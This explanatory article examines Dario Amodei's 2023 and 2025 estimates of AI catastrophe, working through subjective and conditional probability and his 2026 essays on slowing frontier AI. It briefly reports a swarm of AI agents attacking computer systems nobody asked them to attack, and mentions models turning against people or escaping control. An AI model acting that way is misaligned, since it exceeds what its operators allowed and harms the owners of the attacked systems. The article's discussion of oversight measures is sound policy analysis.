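# Dario Amodei's "10 to 25 percent" and "25 percent" estimates of AI catastrophe: what they assume and what period they cover

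## What Amodei said in 2023 and 2025, and the terms needed to read it

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude family of AI models. He worked at OpenAI while it built GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early large language models, and left at the end of 2020, as he told the Council on Foreign Relations. The next year he founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and several other former OpenAI staff. In an interview with Fortune (2023), he said the group shared two beliefs, that models keep improving as developers give them more computing power and that this would not be enough on its own. Amodei sells this technology and also talks publicly about how badly it could go, and interviewers repeatedly ask him to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

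P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. The term began as shorthand among online rationalists and AI researchers, and newspapers picked it up in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. People who give a p(doom) differ in what they count as a catastrophe, what they assume and what period they cover. The choice of outcome alone can more than halve the number. In April 2023 Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on keeping AI systems under human control, put the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building highly capable AI at about 50 percent. His figure for human extinction was about 20 percent.

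In October 2023 Amodei gave a range of 10 to 25 percent, which he repeated in June 2026, according to the interview summary in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). In September 2025 he gave a single figure of 25 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) still cited that figure a year later, alongside estimates of 10 to 20 percent from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and up to 20 percent from Elon Musk. Hinton's estimate is for human extinction, while Amodei's is for things going "really, really badly", which may or may not be the same event.

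Anyone using Amodei's figures needs to know whether they already account for the work that Anthropic and others do to prevent a catastrophe, and by what date the catastrophe would have to happen. His statements in 2023 and 2025 were both brief, so we start with them.

### The 2023 statement

Amodei gave the 10 to 25 percent range on The Logan Bartlett Show, a podcast hosted by Logan Bartlett, a software investor at the venture capital firm Redpoint Ventures. The episode, *Dario Amodei’s (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030* (2023), came out on 6 October 2023 and runs for an hour and 49 minutes. A chapter titled "Probability of AI Catastrophe" starts at 1:38:03 and lasts less than three minutes. Before that, the two men discussed Amodei's biggest safety concerns, whether the industry should pause, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's commitments about which safeguards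 more capable models require.

According to Blaze Media's *Google invests $2 billion in AI company*, Amodei put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at "somewhere between 10 percent and 25 percent".

In remarks quoted by IBTimes UK, Amodei explained that he was counting the risk of "something going wrong with the model itself", the risk that people, organisations or nation states misuse it, and the risk that it sets them against one another. His estimate would therefore include an AI system escaping control, a terrorist group using a well-behaved system to make a weapon, and a war starting because one country fears another's lead in AI.

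Combining these risks into one event makes the event broader and more probable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone puts the risk from the model itself at 10 percent and the risks from misuse and from conflict at 5 percent each. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one of them happens is 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95, or just under 19 percent. A listener who thinks AI catastrophe means only machines escaping control would take the speaker's figure for that event to be 19 percent instead of 10. The published quotations from the podcast don't give separate figures for Amodei's three sources of risk, so readers can't calculate his probability for any one of them from his range.

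His phrase for the outcome is also broader than extinction. An engineered pandemic that killed a third of the world's people and brought down most governments would surely count as catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, but it would leave billions alive. Much of the coverage missed this distinction. Blaze Media's headline said Amodei had admitted to a one in four chance of AI "destroying humanity", and NewsBusters' *Ex-ChatGPT Researcher* (2023) said he had warned of a one-in-four chance of "wiping out humanity". Both outlets gave only the top of his range and replaced his outcome with a worse one, although both quoted his actual sentence further down. The campaign group Control AI also took him to mean extinction, and complained to IBTimes UK about firms that thought their products might "kill you all". Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)*, a podcast episode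 from the same month, quoted the phrase and the range intact despite its title, and pointed out that even on Amodei's estimate the most likely future was a more boring one.

Amodei described the other 75 to 90 percent as the chance that "this technology is developed and everything goes fine". The endpoints match his range for catastrophe, since 25 and 75 add up to 100, as do 10 and 90. If he meant the two ranges as complements, they exclude middling results, such as a serious accident from which the world recovers in a decade, and futures in which nobody builds the technology. A forecaster who saw a real chance of a worldwide halt to AI development would have to subtract it from one of the two ranges. So Amodei either thought development was close to certain or took it for granted and was describing what would follow. He was speaking on a podcast and may not have worked out the arithmetic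 of every clause. But "this technology is developed" is the closest his 2023 remarks come to stating a condition, and it concerns whether AI is built, not how much safety work anyone does.

Press reports quote this sentence differently, which limits how much can be inferred from it. Blaze Media quotes Amodei as beginning with "That means", which would make the 75 to 90 percent simply 100 percent minus the figure before it. IBTimes UK has "I do believe", which sounds more like a separate judgement. NewsBusters has neither phrase. All three give the same numbers and include the words "everything goes fine".

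Amodei had already given a similar range in July 2023, when Jeremy Kahn of Fortune (2023) asked him whether he was an optimist or a pessimist about AI. Amodei guessed that things would go "really well", with a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong". In the same sentence, he turned to what was "incumbent on us" to do about it. People who warn of risks often combine an estimate with an appeal in this way, and it is then unclear whether the estimate already assumes the effort the speaker is asking for or describes what happens without it. Amodei also gave Kahn an order of events but no date. He said that the existential risks would not arrive "tomorrow" and that they lay "at the end of that exponential", meaning the rapid growth in what AI systems can do.

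### The 2025 statement

On 17 September 2025, almost two years after the podcast, Amodei spoke at the AI+ DC Summit, which the news company Axios held in Washington. According to Axios (2025), the main topics of the day were the Trump administration's race with China, regulation, job losses and safety. Amodei's interview opened the programme (Axios, *Washington's next big debate*, 2025). Axios' chief executive, Jim VandeHei, interviewed him alongside Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic and heads its policy work.

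Axios' *Amodei on AI* reported that one of those questions was about Amodei's "(p)doom number". Amodei said, "I really hate that term," but gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go "really, really well".

Accounts of the question differ. According to a social media post from the summit, reproduced in Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance*, VandeHei asked for the probability that AI "ends in disaster". Axios' own article defined p(doom) as the probability that "things go south with AI", then narrowed that to AI destroying humanity. Three months earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) had used only the narrow definition, with superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) as the destroyer. These outcomes differ greatly in severity. If Amodei accepted the narrow definition, he was giving a 25 percent chance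 of extinction or something like it, but his figure covers more if he was answering in his own terms. The second reading seems better, because he had just said that he disliked the interviewer's term and then used a phrase of his own. On that reading, extinction is one of the ways for things to go really, really badly, and his probability for extinction alone is 25 percent or lower.

As in 2023, the two percentages add up to 100, which leaves no separate category for outcomes in between. This is easier to notice here because Amodei discussed such an outcome in the same interview. Windows Central reported that he told VandeHei white-collar jobs could disappear within one to five years and unemployment could reach double digits, and that he thought the government would probably have to support people through the transition. Unless he would count mass unemployment as things going "really, really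 badly", it has to fit somewhere in the 75 percent of futures that go "really, really well". Most likely, he was dividing the future into two broad categories while speaking on stage, and "really, really well" means something like "no catastrophe, and great benefits in the end". The 75 percent is therefore poor evidence that he expected a smooth transition.

Amodei gave a time period for his job forecast but only a percentage for catastrophe. He also hedged the job forecast, saying, according to Axios, "When an exponential is moving very quickly, you can't be sure."

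VandeHei also asked whether Anthropic worried about creating a monster. Clark said that it did, a lot, and that this was why the company had invested in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the inside of a model to find out how it reasons and what drives it. If researchers find a model thinking in a dangerous way, Clark said, they can retrain it. In the reported exchange, no one connected this work to the 25 percent, and Amodei did not say that the figure assumes interpretability succeeds or that it would be higher if Anthropic stopped. A Windows Central writer later argued that governments need to act "if that number is ever going to come down". He took the 25 percent as the risk on the present course, which better policy could reduce. This is a natural reading of Amodei's words, but not the only possible one.

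### What each statement specifies

A forecast that can be checked later needs an outcome, a probability, a period and any conditions the forecaster assumes. The table compares Amodei's two statements on these four points.

| Occasion | Question asked | Outcome named | Range or single number | Condition stated | Period stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Podcast, October 2023 | The "Probability of AI Catastrophe" (the chapter's title) | Something goes "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | Range: 10 to 25 percent | None, unless "this technology is developed" counts | None; the episode's title has "Through 2030" |
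| Summit, September 2025 | His "(p)doom number" | Things go "really, really badly" | Single number: 25 percent | None | None |

The words "Through 2030" come from the title of the whole episode, which the show described as a discussion of predictions for the AI industry in "2024, 2025, and beyond". The quoted sentence does not link the 10 to 25 percent to 2030.

With the last two columns this bare, the meaning of the figures depends on what kind of probability Amodei had in mind.

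### Subjective probability

Amodei's figures are subjective probabilities, which express how strongly a person believes something will happen, on a scale from 0 (certain that it won't) to 1 (certain that it will). An insurer can set fire premiums by counting how many houses burned down last year, but nobody can estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe this way, because there is no record of past civilisations that built advanced AI.

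The philosopher Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s, made the idea precise by way of betting. Imagine a ticket that pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks 25 cents is the fair price for the ticket, whether buying or selling, has a subjective probability of 25 percent. The same device explains why such numbers have to obey rules. A person who puts 40 percent on an event and 75 percent on its opposite would pay $1.15 for a pair of tickets that can only ever return a dollar. To avoid sure losses of this sort, the probabilities of outcomes that exclude one another and cover every possibility have to add up to 100 percent. (For the end of civilisation the bet is only a thought experiment, since the winner would have trouble collecting.)

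The rules of probability do not determine the right number. One person can put the chance of catastrophe at 2 percent and another at 60 percent, and both can be perfectly consistent. One outcome will not settle their disagreement either, because it can make an estimate look bad without contradicting it. A weather forecaster makes hundreds of forecasts, so anyone can check whether it rained on about a quarter of the days when she said 25 percent. Amodei has no such series of forecasts for AI catastrophes.

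Subjective probabilities also depend on what the speaker chooses to take into account. In June 2024, Hinton put the risk above 50 percent based only on his own impression, but at 10 to 20 percent after allowing for other experts' opinions. Both were honest estimates of the same risk, and they differ by a factor of at least two and a half.

A speaker may give a range such as 10 to 25 percent because he can't choose between the numbers in it, or because he thinks the answer depends on what counts as a "catastrophe". To make a single bet, he would still have to name one price. If every value in the range seemed equally plausible to him, the fair price would be the midpoint, 17.5 cents for a bet that pays a dollar. Amodei did not pick a single number within his range.

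### Conditional and unconditional probability

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true. Write C for an AI catastrophe and E for an adequate safety effort. Then P(C|E), which one reads as "the probability of C given E", is the chance of a catastrophe in a world where the safety effort is adequate. The definition is a ratio:

P(C|E) = P(C and E) / P(E)

This is the probability of a catastrophe, counting only the futures in which the effort succeeds.

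The unconditional probability, P(C), throws nothing away. It averages over the futures with adequate effort and those without, and gives each kind as much weight as it is likely. Probability textbooks call this the law of total probability:

P(C) = P(E)·P(C|E) + P(not E)·P(C|not E)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 70 percent chance that companies and governments make an adequate safety effort, and that the risk of catastrophe would then be 10 percent. She gives the remaining 30 percent to an inadequate effort, under which she puts the risk at 60 percent. Her unconditional estimate is

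0.70 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.07 + 0.18 = 0.25

She can sincerely say "25 percent" even though the risk is not 25 percent in either of the two situations she imagines. The case where the effort falls short accounts for 18 of the 25 points, or 72 percent of the total risk. These numbers are invented, and Amodei gave no such breakdown in the quoted remarks of 2023 or 2025. He did use the vocabulary in September 2026, when he said that he "used to talk" in "unconditional probabilities".

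An unconditional estimate can also change when nothing about the technology has changed. If the same forecaster loses faith in governments and lowers the chance of an adequate effort from 70 to 50 percent, her overall figure rises to 35 percent (0.50 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.60), even though she thinks AI is just as dangerous as before under each kind of effort.

Readers can't work backwards from the total without more information. A second forecaster might think that the risk is 25 percent with or without safety work. He would report the same number as the first but disagree with him about whether the work is worth funding.

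An estimate is "unconditional" with respect to a factor if the speaker has averaged over the ways that factor could turn out, though the estimate still rests on the speaker's beliefs about the world. Amodei's phrase "this technology is developed" suggests that he could have averaged over the quality of the safety effort while taking the development of the technology as given. If there is a 90 percent chance that anyone builds it, and no risk if nobody does, a 25 percent risk given development becomes 22.5 percent overall. The gap between the conditional and unconditional estimates is small when development is nearly certain. It can be much larger for safety effort, because the risk may differ greatly between a good effort and a poor one.

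Suppose, then, that a speaker's "25 percent" is a conditional estimate, the risk given that the safety effort is adequate. Keep the other numbers from the example: a 70 percent chance of adequate effort, and a 60 percent risk without it. The speaker's overall estimate would have to be

0.70 × 0.25 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.355

or 35.5 percent, well above the number that the audience heard.

The error can also run the other way. A business-as-usual estimate is a conditional estimate that assumes no safety effort beyond what is already under way. If "25 percent" is an estimate of that kind, and the speaker sees a 60 percent chance of further effort that would cut the risk to 10 percent, the overall figure is

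0.60 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.16

or 16 percent.

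## Whether the figures already allow for safety efforts

Amodei's "25 percent" can mean at least four things, depending on what he took for granted when he said it.

Amodei's estimate may be unconditional, meaning that it already averages over how much safety work companies and governments might do. If so, readers can take it as a measure of how worried he was without adjusting it.

He may instead have assumed that safety efforts will continue at least at their present level, with Anthropic and its rivals keeping their safety teams, honouring their commitments and testing models before release. The 25 percent figure would then exclude futures in which competition leads companies to drop this work. Those futures are presumably more dangerous, so his overall forecast would be higher than 25 percent.

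A business-as-usual estimate sets a ceiling instead, and leaves out the futures in which, say, a frightening accident brings new laws and ten times the research money. If Amodei was giving one of these, his overall forecast would be lower than 25 percent. (Someone who says "if things carry on as they are" may well mean both the floor and the ceiling.)

He may also have assumed that someone builds powerful AI, his term for AI that is more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can act on its own for long periods. This assumption is about whether the technology arrives, so he could combine it with any of the other three: averaging over possible levels of safety effort, assuming a minimum, or assuming a maximum.

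An invented example shows how much these can differ. A forecaster thinks there is a 90 percent chance that someone builds powerful AI, and no risk of catastrophe if nobody does. She thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the world cuts back its safety effort, in which case powerful AI would carry a 50 percent risk. She sees a 40 percent chance that the effort stays about the same, which would make the risk 25 percent, and a 40 percent chance that it increases, which would make the risk 10 percent.

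| What she takes for granted | Futures she leaves out | Calculation | Her figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (overall forecast) | None | 0.90 × (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.25 + 0.40 × 0.10) | 22 percent |
| Present efforts continue | Those in which effort falls | 0.90 × (0.40 × 0.25 + 0.40 × 0.10) / 0.80 | 16 percent |
| Someone builds powerful AI | Those without powerful AI | 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.25 + 0.40 × 0.10 | 24 percent |
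| No further effort (business as usual) | Those in which effort rises | 0.90 × (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.25) / 0.60 | 30 percent |

She could give any of these answers without changing any of her beliefs. The answers differ by up to 14 points, almost the width of the range Amodei gave in 2023.

### What the wording of 2023 and 2025 favours

Amodei attached no condition to either figure, on The Logan Bartlett Show or at the summit. In July 2023 he told Fortune there was a risk that this "will go wrong", where a speaker with a condition in mind might have said "would". As far as the reports show, his interviewers did not add a condition either, and the version of VandeHei's question that Windows Central reproduced contains none.

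Other people do state the conditions on their estimates. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects estimates from well-known researchers. Christiano's estimates cover the ten years after "building powerful AI", which he defines as AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. A reader who doubts anyone will ever build such AI could accept his figures and still expect no catastrophe.

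Sometimes the condition on an estimate appears only in the question. In 2011 an interviewer asked Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, how likely human extinction was "as a result of badly done AI". Legg answered, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." Quoted without the question, his answer looks like a forecast for AI in general.

So the missing "if" is only weak evidence of an overall forecast, because people often leave conditions unsaid when they talk about dangers that someone can reduce. A doctor who tells a smoker that he has a 25 percent chance of a heart attack in the next ten years probably means if he keeps smoking, and both of them know it. An AI catastrophe is more like the heart attack than like rain, which can be forecast without such a condition because nobody can do anything about it. Emad Mostaque, who founded the image-generation company Stability AI, put his p(doom) at 50 percent, "especially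 given the approach we are taking right now". His listeners can't tell whether he had already allowed for a change of approach, or how much a change would lower the number.

The context of the estimates gives some support to the idea that Amodei assumed present efforts would continue. He and Bartlett had discussed Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy about 48 minutes before they discussed catastrophe, and in 2025 Clark described the company's interpretability research in the same interview as the 25 percent. The head of a company who fully intends to continue its safety work may not consider futures in which that work ends. But in 2023 Amodei also counted misuse by nation states and conflict between them, which Anthropic can do little about by keeping its own promises. To assume a minimum level of effort against those risks, he would have had to assume that the rest of the world kept up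 its efforts too, and he didn't say that he did.

The appeals for more effort that Amodei made alongside the numbers are compatible with either reading. He told Fortune that it was "incumbent on us" to do something about the risk, and Axios reported his view that being realistic about the dangers is key to a good outcome. On the business-as-usual reading, which draws on these appeals, the number describes what happens if nobody listens. The appeals also fit an overall forecast, because that can fall if people do more than the forecaster expected.

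The business-as-usual reading also implies that Amodei's 2023 estimate gave a 75 to 90 percent chance of everything going fine even if nobody did more about safety than they were doing in October 2023, when the Responsible Scaling Policy was a few weeks old. He may have believed that, but it would have been an optimistic view for someone who had co-founded a company to do safety work.

Amodei's words give more support to the condition that someone builds powerful AI, because he described the good outcome as one in which "this technology is developed". This condition also makes the least difference to the figures, since he seems to think development is close to certain. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reported that in September 2026 he was still arguing against a complete ban on the grounds that other countries, including authoritarian ones, would build the technology anyway.

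Amodei had another chance to state a condition in 2026, when Emily Chang of Bloomberg interviewed him for her programme The Circuit. A photo caption in Egypt Independent dates the interview to 30 April, and Bloomberg published the extended version in June. According to the summary in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he reaffirmed the 10 to 25 percent, but Chang brought up the range, as a chance of "civilizational collapse". He didn't dispute or qualify it, and replied that Anthropic's actions lower the probability more than they raise it. This leaves unclear whether the range already includes the company's work. It does if he meant that the risk would be higher without Anthropic. If he meant that the company was still bringing the risk down from 10 to 25 percent, the range describes the risk before that work has had its effect.

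### An author who gave both numbers

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord dealt with this ambiguity in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He estimated a 1 in 6 chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years, meaning human extinction or some other permanent destruction of humanity's potential. He put the chance of one caused by AI that is not aligned with human values at 1 in 10. He expected people to take the risks more seriously as they grew, and his estimates allowed for that response. He wrote that they would have been substantially higher if he had assumed that concern and spending would stay at their present levels.

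Ord used Russian roulette to describe the difference. He thought humanity was heading for a game with two bullets in the gun, but he expected it to remove one before pulling the trigger. Two bullets in six chambers make a risk of 1 in 3, twice his forecast. The comparison is a figure of speech, not a separate calculation, and it covers all existential risks together. He did not give a business-as-usual number for AI alone.

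Ord put the lower numbers in his table because business-as-usual estimates would overstate the chance that a catastrophe happens. The gap between his two estimates of total risk shows that he expected humanity's response to cut it roughly in half. He added that a better response than he expected could bring it below 1 in 6. A forecast can therefore already allow for substantial effort even when its author calls for more.

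Nobody can make this comparison for Amodei because he gave only one of the two numbers and didn't say which. Suppose he expected, as Ord did, that the world's response would halve the risk. If his 25 percent is an overall forecast, his business-as-usual estimate would be 50 percent. If it is his business-as-usual estimate, his overall forecast would be 12.5 percent. These are very different views of the future, and what he said in Washington is consistent with both.

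Ord's 1 in 10 for AI is also not conditional on anyone building it. He started from the overall view among experts, which gave about a one in two chance that AI would outperform people at almost every task within the coming century. If there is no risk without such AI, an overall risk of 1 in 10 would be 1 in 5 given that it arrives. Stating the condition would therefore double the estimate of a forecaster that unsure about development, but it would hardly change Amodei's.

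### The "unconditional probabilities" remark

The most direct evidence about what Amodei meant is what he told the CNN presenter Anderson Cooper on 12 September 2026. Earlier that week, a researcher named Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic. According to NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?*, he wrote on social media that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Cooper repeated the phrase when he asked Amodei, "Do you believe, earnestly believe that AI could kill all humans?" He then asked for the percentage.

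Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed with him, but he did not give a percentage of his own. The fullest published account is a report by the Indian news agency ANI, which The Tribune ran as *Chance that things go wrong*. In it, Amodei says, "these unconditional probabilities, I used to talk in that way", and explains that this was "an easy way to express" that there is some chance of things going wrong. He said he now found it more illuminating to break the probability down into the paths that lead to good and bad outcomes.

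Taken literally, this means the probabilities Amodei used to give were unconditional, so they were overall forecasts that already allowed for safety efforts. But we need to know what he was referring to before relying on this.

Amodei began the sentence with "I think I already said", and the reports punctuate what follows differently. NDTV has "I think I already said these unconditional probabilities", followed by a full stop. In that version, he was reminding Cooper that he had already given such figures in public, probably the ones from the podcast and the summit. The Tribune and NDTV Profit put a comma after "said", which could mean that he had already made the point about unconditional probabilities elsewhere, perhaps earlier in the conversation or in another interview that weekend. He also spoke to CBS on the Saturday, but the remarks about danger that CBS News quoted were about the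 speed of progress and the need to slow down, so they do little to explain the phrase.

Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?* took a third view, that Amodei was describing how people in general discuss AI risk. He may have partly meant that, but in every version he goes on to say "I used to talk" that way, so he was including himself. The NDTV version ties the word "unconditional" most closely to his own earlier numbers. The other versions link the two more loosely, through his description of a habit.

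Amodei's later account may not reflect what he meant at the time. He spoke to Cooper in September 2026, almost three years after the podcast and a year after the summit, and people don't always remember accurately what they had in mind years ago. He also had a new way of talking about risk that he wanted to contrast with the old one. But that same day he had published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and it would have helped his case to describe the 25 percent as the risk if nobody did anything more. He instead called such numbers unconditional, which makes the business-as-usual reading less likely.

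Amodei also named neither figure. The only percentage in his answer is 10 percent, which he gave as an example of a statement that makes the future sound like "a roll of the dice". This could be the bottom of his own 2023 range. It could equally echo that week's news, since CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* had reported another of his employees giving that estimate a few days before. The words "used to" also fit a podcast from 2023 better than an interview from the previous September. Still, the 25 percent is one of the best-known examples of Amodei stating a bare probability, and it would be odd if his description of that habit excluded it.

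Cooper's question was about AI killing all humans, while both of Amodei's figures are for broader outcomes. This difference matters a great deal when comparing the sizes of his estimates, but much less when asking whether they allow for safety efforts. Amodei was describing how he used to express risk, whatever the outcome.

Perhaps the most serious doubt is whether Amodei meant "unconditional" in its technical sense, since in conversation the word might mean only "bare" or "not broken down". He knows the technical sense well, having spent years building language models, which estimate the conditional probability of the next piece of text given what came before. The rest of his answer fits that sense too. He told Cooper that the risk would be very low on the right paths and "even higher than that" on the wrong ones, so the single number lies between the two, as an average would.

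Even in its technical sense, the word doesn't specify which factors he had averaged over. Amodei was contrasting single numbers with an account of what the industry and governments might do, so the remark is good evidence that he was not holding their efforts fixed. But it is little evidence of whether he assumed that powerful AI would arrive. His explanation that this was an easy way to talk also suggests that he may never have estimated the separate cases and combined them. He could have reached an overall figure by asking himself how worried he was, in which case there would be no separate estimates behind it.

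The remark is still strong enough evidence that both figures are best read as overall forecasts, probably assuming that powerful AI is developed. The wording in 2023 already suggested this reading. Amodei said so little in 2025 that most of the support for reading that figure the same way comes from the remark. I would not use the remark to support an argument that fails if he was using the word loosely. Anyone who quotes the 25 percent as the risk "if we do nothing", or as the risk that remains "despite our best efforts", is adding a condition that Amodei did not state.

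### Effort and difficulty

An overall forecast averages over both how much effort people put into safety and how hard the alignment problem is, which is the problem of making a very capable AI system do what people want. People can choose the effort but not the difficulty, although research can help them find out how hard the problem is.

Anthropic drew this distinction in "Core Views on AI Safety", a statement of its strategy from March 2023, seven months before the podcast. The company said it did not know how hard it would be to make AI safe, and it described three broad scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, are largely enough, and there is very little chance of a catastrophe from safety failures. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is a real possibility and preventing it takes a substantial scientific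 and engineering effort, but enough focused work can succeed. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people, so the only safe course is not to build it. Anthropic warned that the pessimistic scenario might look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems exist.

More safety research makes the largest difference in the intermediate scenario. In the optimistic one, it has little danger from the model itself left to prevent, though misuse and shifts in international power remain dangers, and Amodei was counting both in 2023. In the pessimistic one, researchers can warn people to stop but can't make the system safe.

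Two forecasters can therefore give the same overall number and disagree about how much safety efforts would help. Suppose, again with invented figures, that Ada and Ben both think an adequate effort is 70 percent likely. They agree that the risk of catastrophe is 5 percent in the optimistic scenario and 80 percent in the pessimistic one, whatever the effort. In the intermediate scenario, both put the risk at 10 percent with an adequate effort and 50 percent without one. They disagree only about how likely each scenario is.

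| Forecaster | Optimistic | Intermediate | Pessimistic | Overall risk | Risk if the effort is adequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 55 percent | 25 percent | 20 percent | 24 percent | 21 percent |
| Ben | 5 percent | 90 percent | 5 percent | 24 percent | 13 percent |

Ada thinks the problem is probably either easy or hopeless, so a guarantee of adequate effort would lower her estimate by only three points. Ben thinks it is almost certainly hard but solvable, so the same guarantee would lower his by eleven. He therefore has much more reason than Ada to spend money on safety research, while she has more reason to ask whether anyone should build the technology.

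A footnote on Yudkowsky and Soares's If Anyone Builds It website makes a similar complaint about p(doom) in general. It calls it defeatist to give one probability instead of several, each for a different response by society. Someone may have a high p(doom) because they think the world mostly can't prevent a catastrophe, or because they think it "can prevent catastrophe but won't". If most people hold the second view and everyone assumes they hold the first, the footnote argues, the numbers could discourage the effort that would have prevented the disaster.

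## Amodei's 2026 account of risk as dependent on choices

In 2026 Amodei began to discuss AI risk in roughly the way that footnote recommends, by describing how the danger depends on what companies and governments do. He published three essays on the subject and gave the CNN interview on the day the second came out. Each time he argued that certain choices can greatly reduce the risk, but he gave no percentage for the risk with or without those choices. The meaning of his claim therefore depends on who must make which choices.

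### January: good odds if people act

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei asked readers to imagine a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" appearing in about 2027, meaning millions of copies of a powerful AI system, each able to work independently. He warned that the AI might turn against people, or that terrorists and dictators might use it. Even if neither happened, it could put large numbers of people out of work, and very fast scientific progress could destabilise the world in other ways. He believed people could overcome these risks if they acted "decisively and carefully", and even said that "our odds are good".

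"People" here includes AI companies and governments. The companies have to learn to train models with reliable characters, look inside them for hidden problems, monitor them in use and publish what goes wrong. Amodei doubted that every company would do this voluntarily, so he wanted legislation, starting with rules on transparency. He also wanted democratic governments to stop sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China.

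A 75 percent chance of success counts as good odds, so the January statement is compatible with a 25 percent risk of catastrophe even if everyone acts well. Amodei also warned that he did not intend anything in the essay to communicate "certainty or even likelihood", because AI might progress more slowly than he imagined and some of the dangers might never appear.

At that point he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on regardless. He saw room only for "slight moderation". If democracies denied their rivals chips, he argued, they would gain a lead of a few years and could use part of it to build more carefully.

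Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI as thezvi, agreed with Amodei that the outcome depends on what people do. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that if AI systems do not get out of control, it will be because people acted wisely to prevent it. But he disagreed with Amodei about where the present course leads. He thought the world was about to go down a path "likely to kill literally everyone", and that Amodei's proposals were far too weak for the danger.

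### September: right paths and wrong paths

By September Amodei had come round to slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons. AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps:

1. Every company at the frontier gives outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, lasting access of the kind an employee has. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess models during training.
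2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They need government support for this, since competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves.
3. The United States and other democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

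Anthropic committed to the first step. It can't take the other two alone. Amodei told Cooper that each step was harder than the one before and that "we may not succeed".

He believed a slowdown "could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong" if it bought "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and if developers used that time to advance alignment. A company that spent the year making its next model more capable would not meet the second condition. The claim also describes a relative reduction, without a starting level of risk. A fall from 60 to 20 percent would be a great reduction, but it would leave a risk that few people would call low.

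Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for one. The models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so using them to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. On this view, slowing down had become very valuable by 2026, so whether a choice is right depends on when people make it.

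He made a stronger claim in the CNN interview, where he said the chance of something going wrong is "very low" on the right paths and "could be even higher than that" on the wrong ones, according to The Tribune's transcript. "That" refers to the 10 percent he had just used as an example, so any figure above 10 percent would fit his description of the wrong paths. The closest he came to an overall assessment was that there is some chance of things going wrong, "but it's not all that high". He said that getting onto the right paths requires the industry, and to some extent the world, to work together.

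### November: against the dice

On 30 November 2026 Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He criticised people who imagine that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice", with a fixed chance of disaster. He wrote that the danger depends heavily on what developers choose to do and how societies govern AI. He thought the risks can never fall to exactly zero, but that the right choices can make them "very small".

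Amodei was more specific here about which choices matter. Whether someone can use a model to carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and how well the developer tests them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see what is happening inside it, and whether the developer is "willing or required" to hold it back when something looks wrong. Most of the essay is about requirements.

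Amodei proposed five principles for legislation, summarised in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Frontier companies would have to assess a new model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, not only when they release it. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and regulators could block dangerous ones. All frontier companies would have to accept embedded evaluators. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next frontier models, except for safety work. Regulators could also stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability levels until safety had improved to match. Amodei left it to a qualified agency to set those levels.

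Amodei wanted these rules to be compulsory because a single company that ignored them could endanger the public. If there were five frontier companies, each 90 percent likely to behave responsibly, and their decisions were independent, the chance that all five would do so would be 0.90 to the fifth power, or about 59 percent. A law that binds all of them would raise that chance, which is a good argument for having one. Anthropic's own measures, such as delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, can only set an example. Amodei described them as experiments and did not promise to make them permanent.

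Setting an example, which he calls a "Race to the Top", is nevertheless central to his case for Anthropic. He argues that if the company shows that careful development attracts customers and staff, its rivals will copy it, and the overall risk will be lower than if Anthropic did not exist. He accepted that the example carries more weight if Anthropic leads the field, but that leading also makes the whole field move faster.

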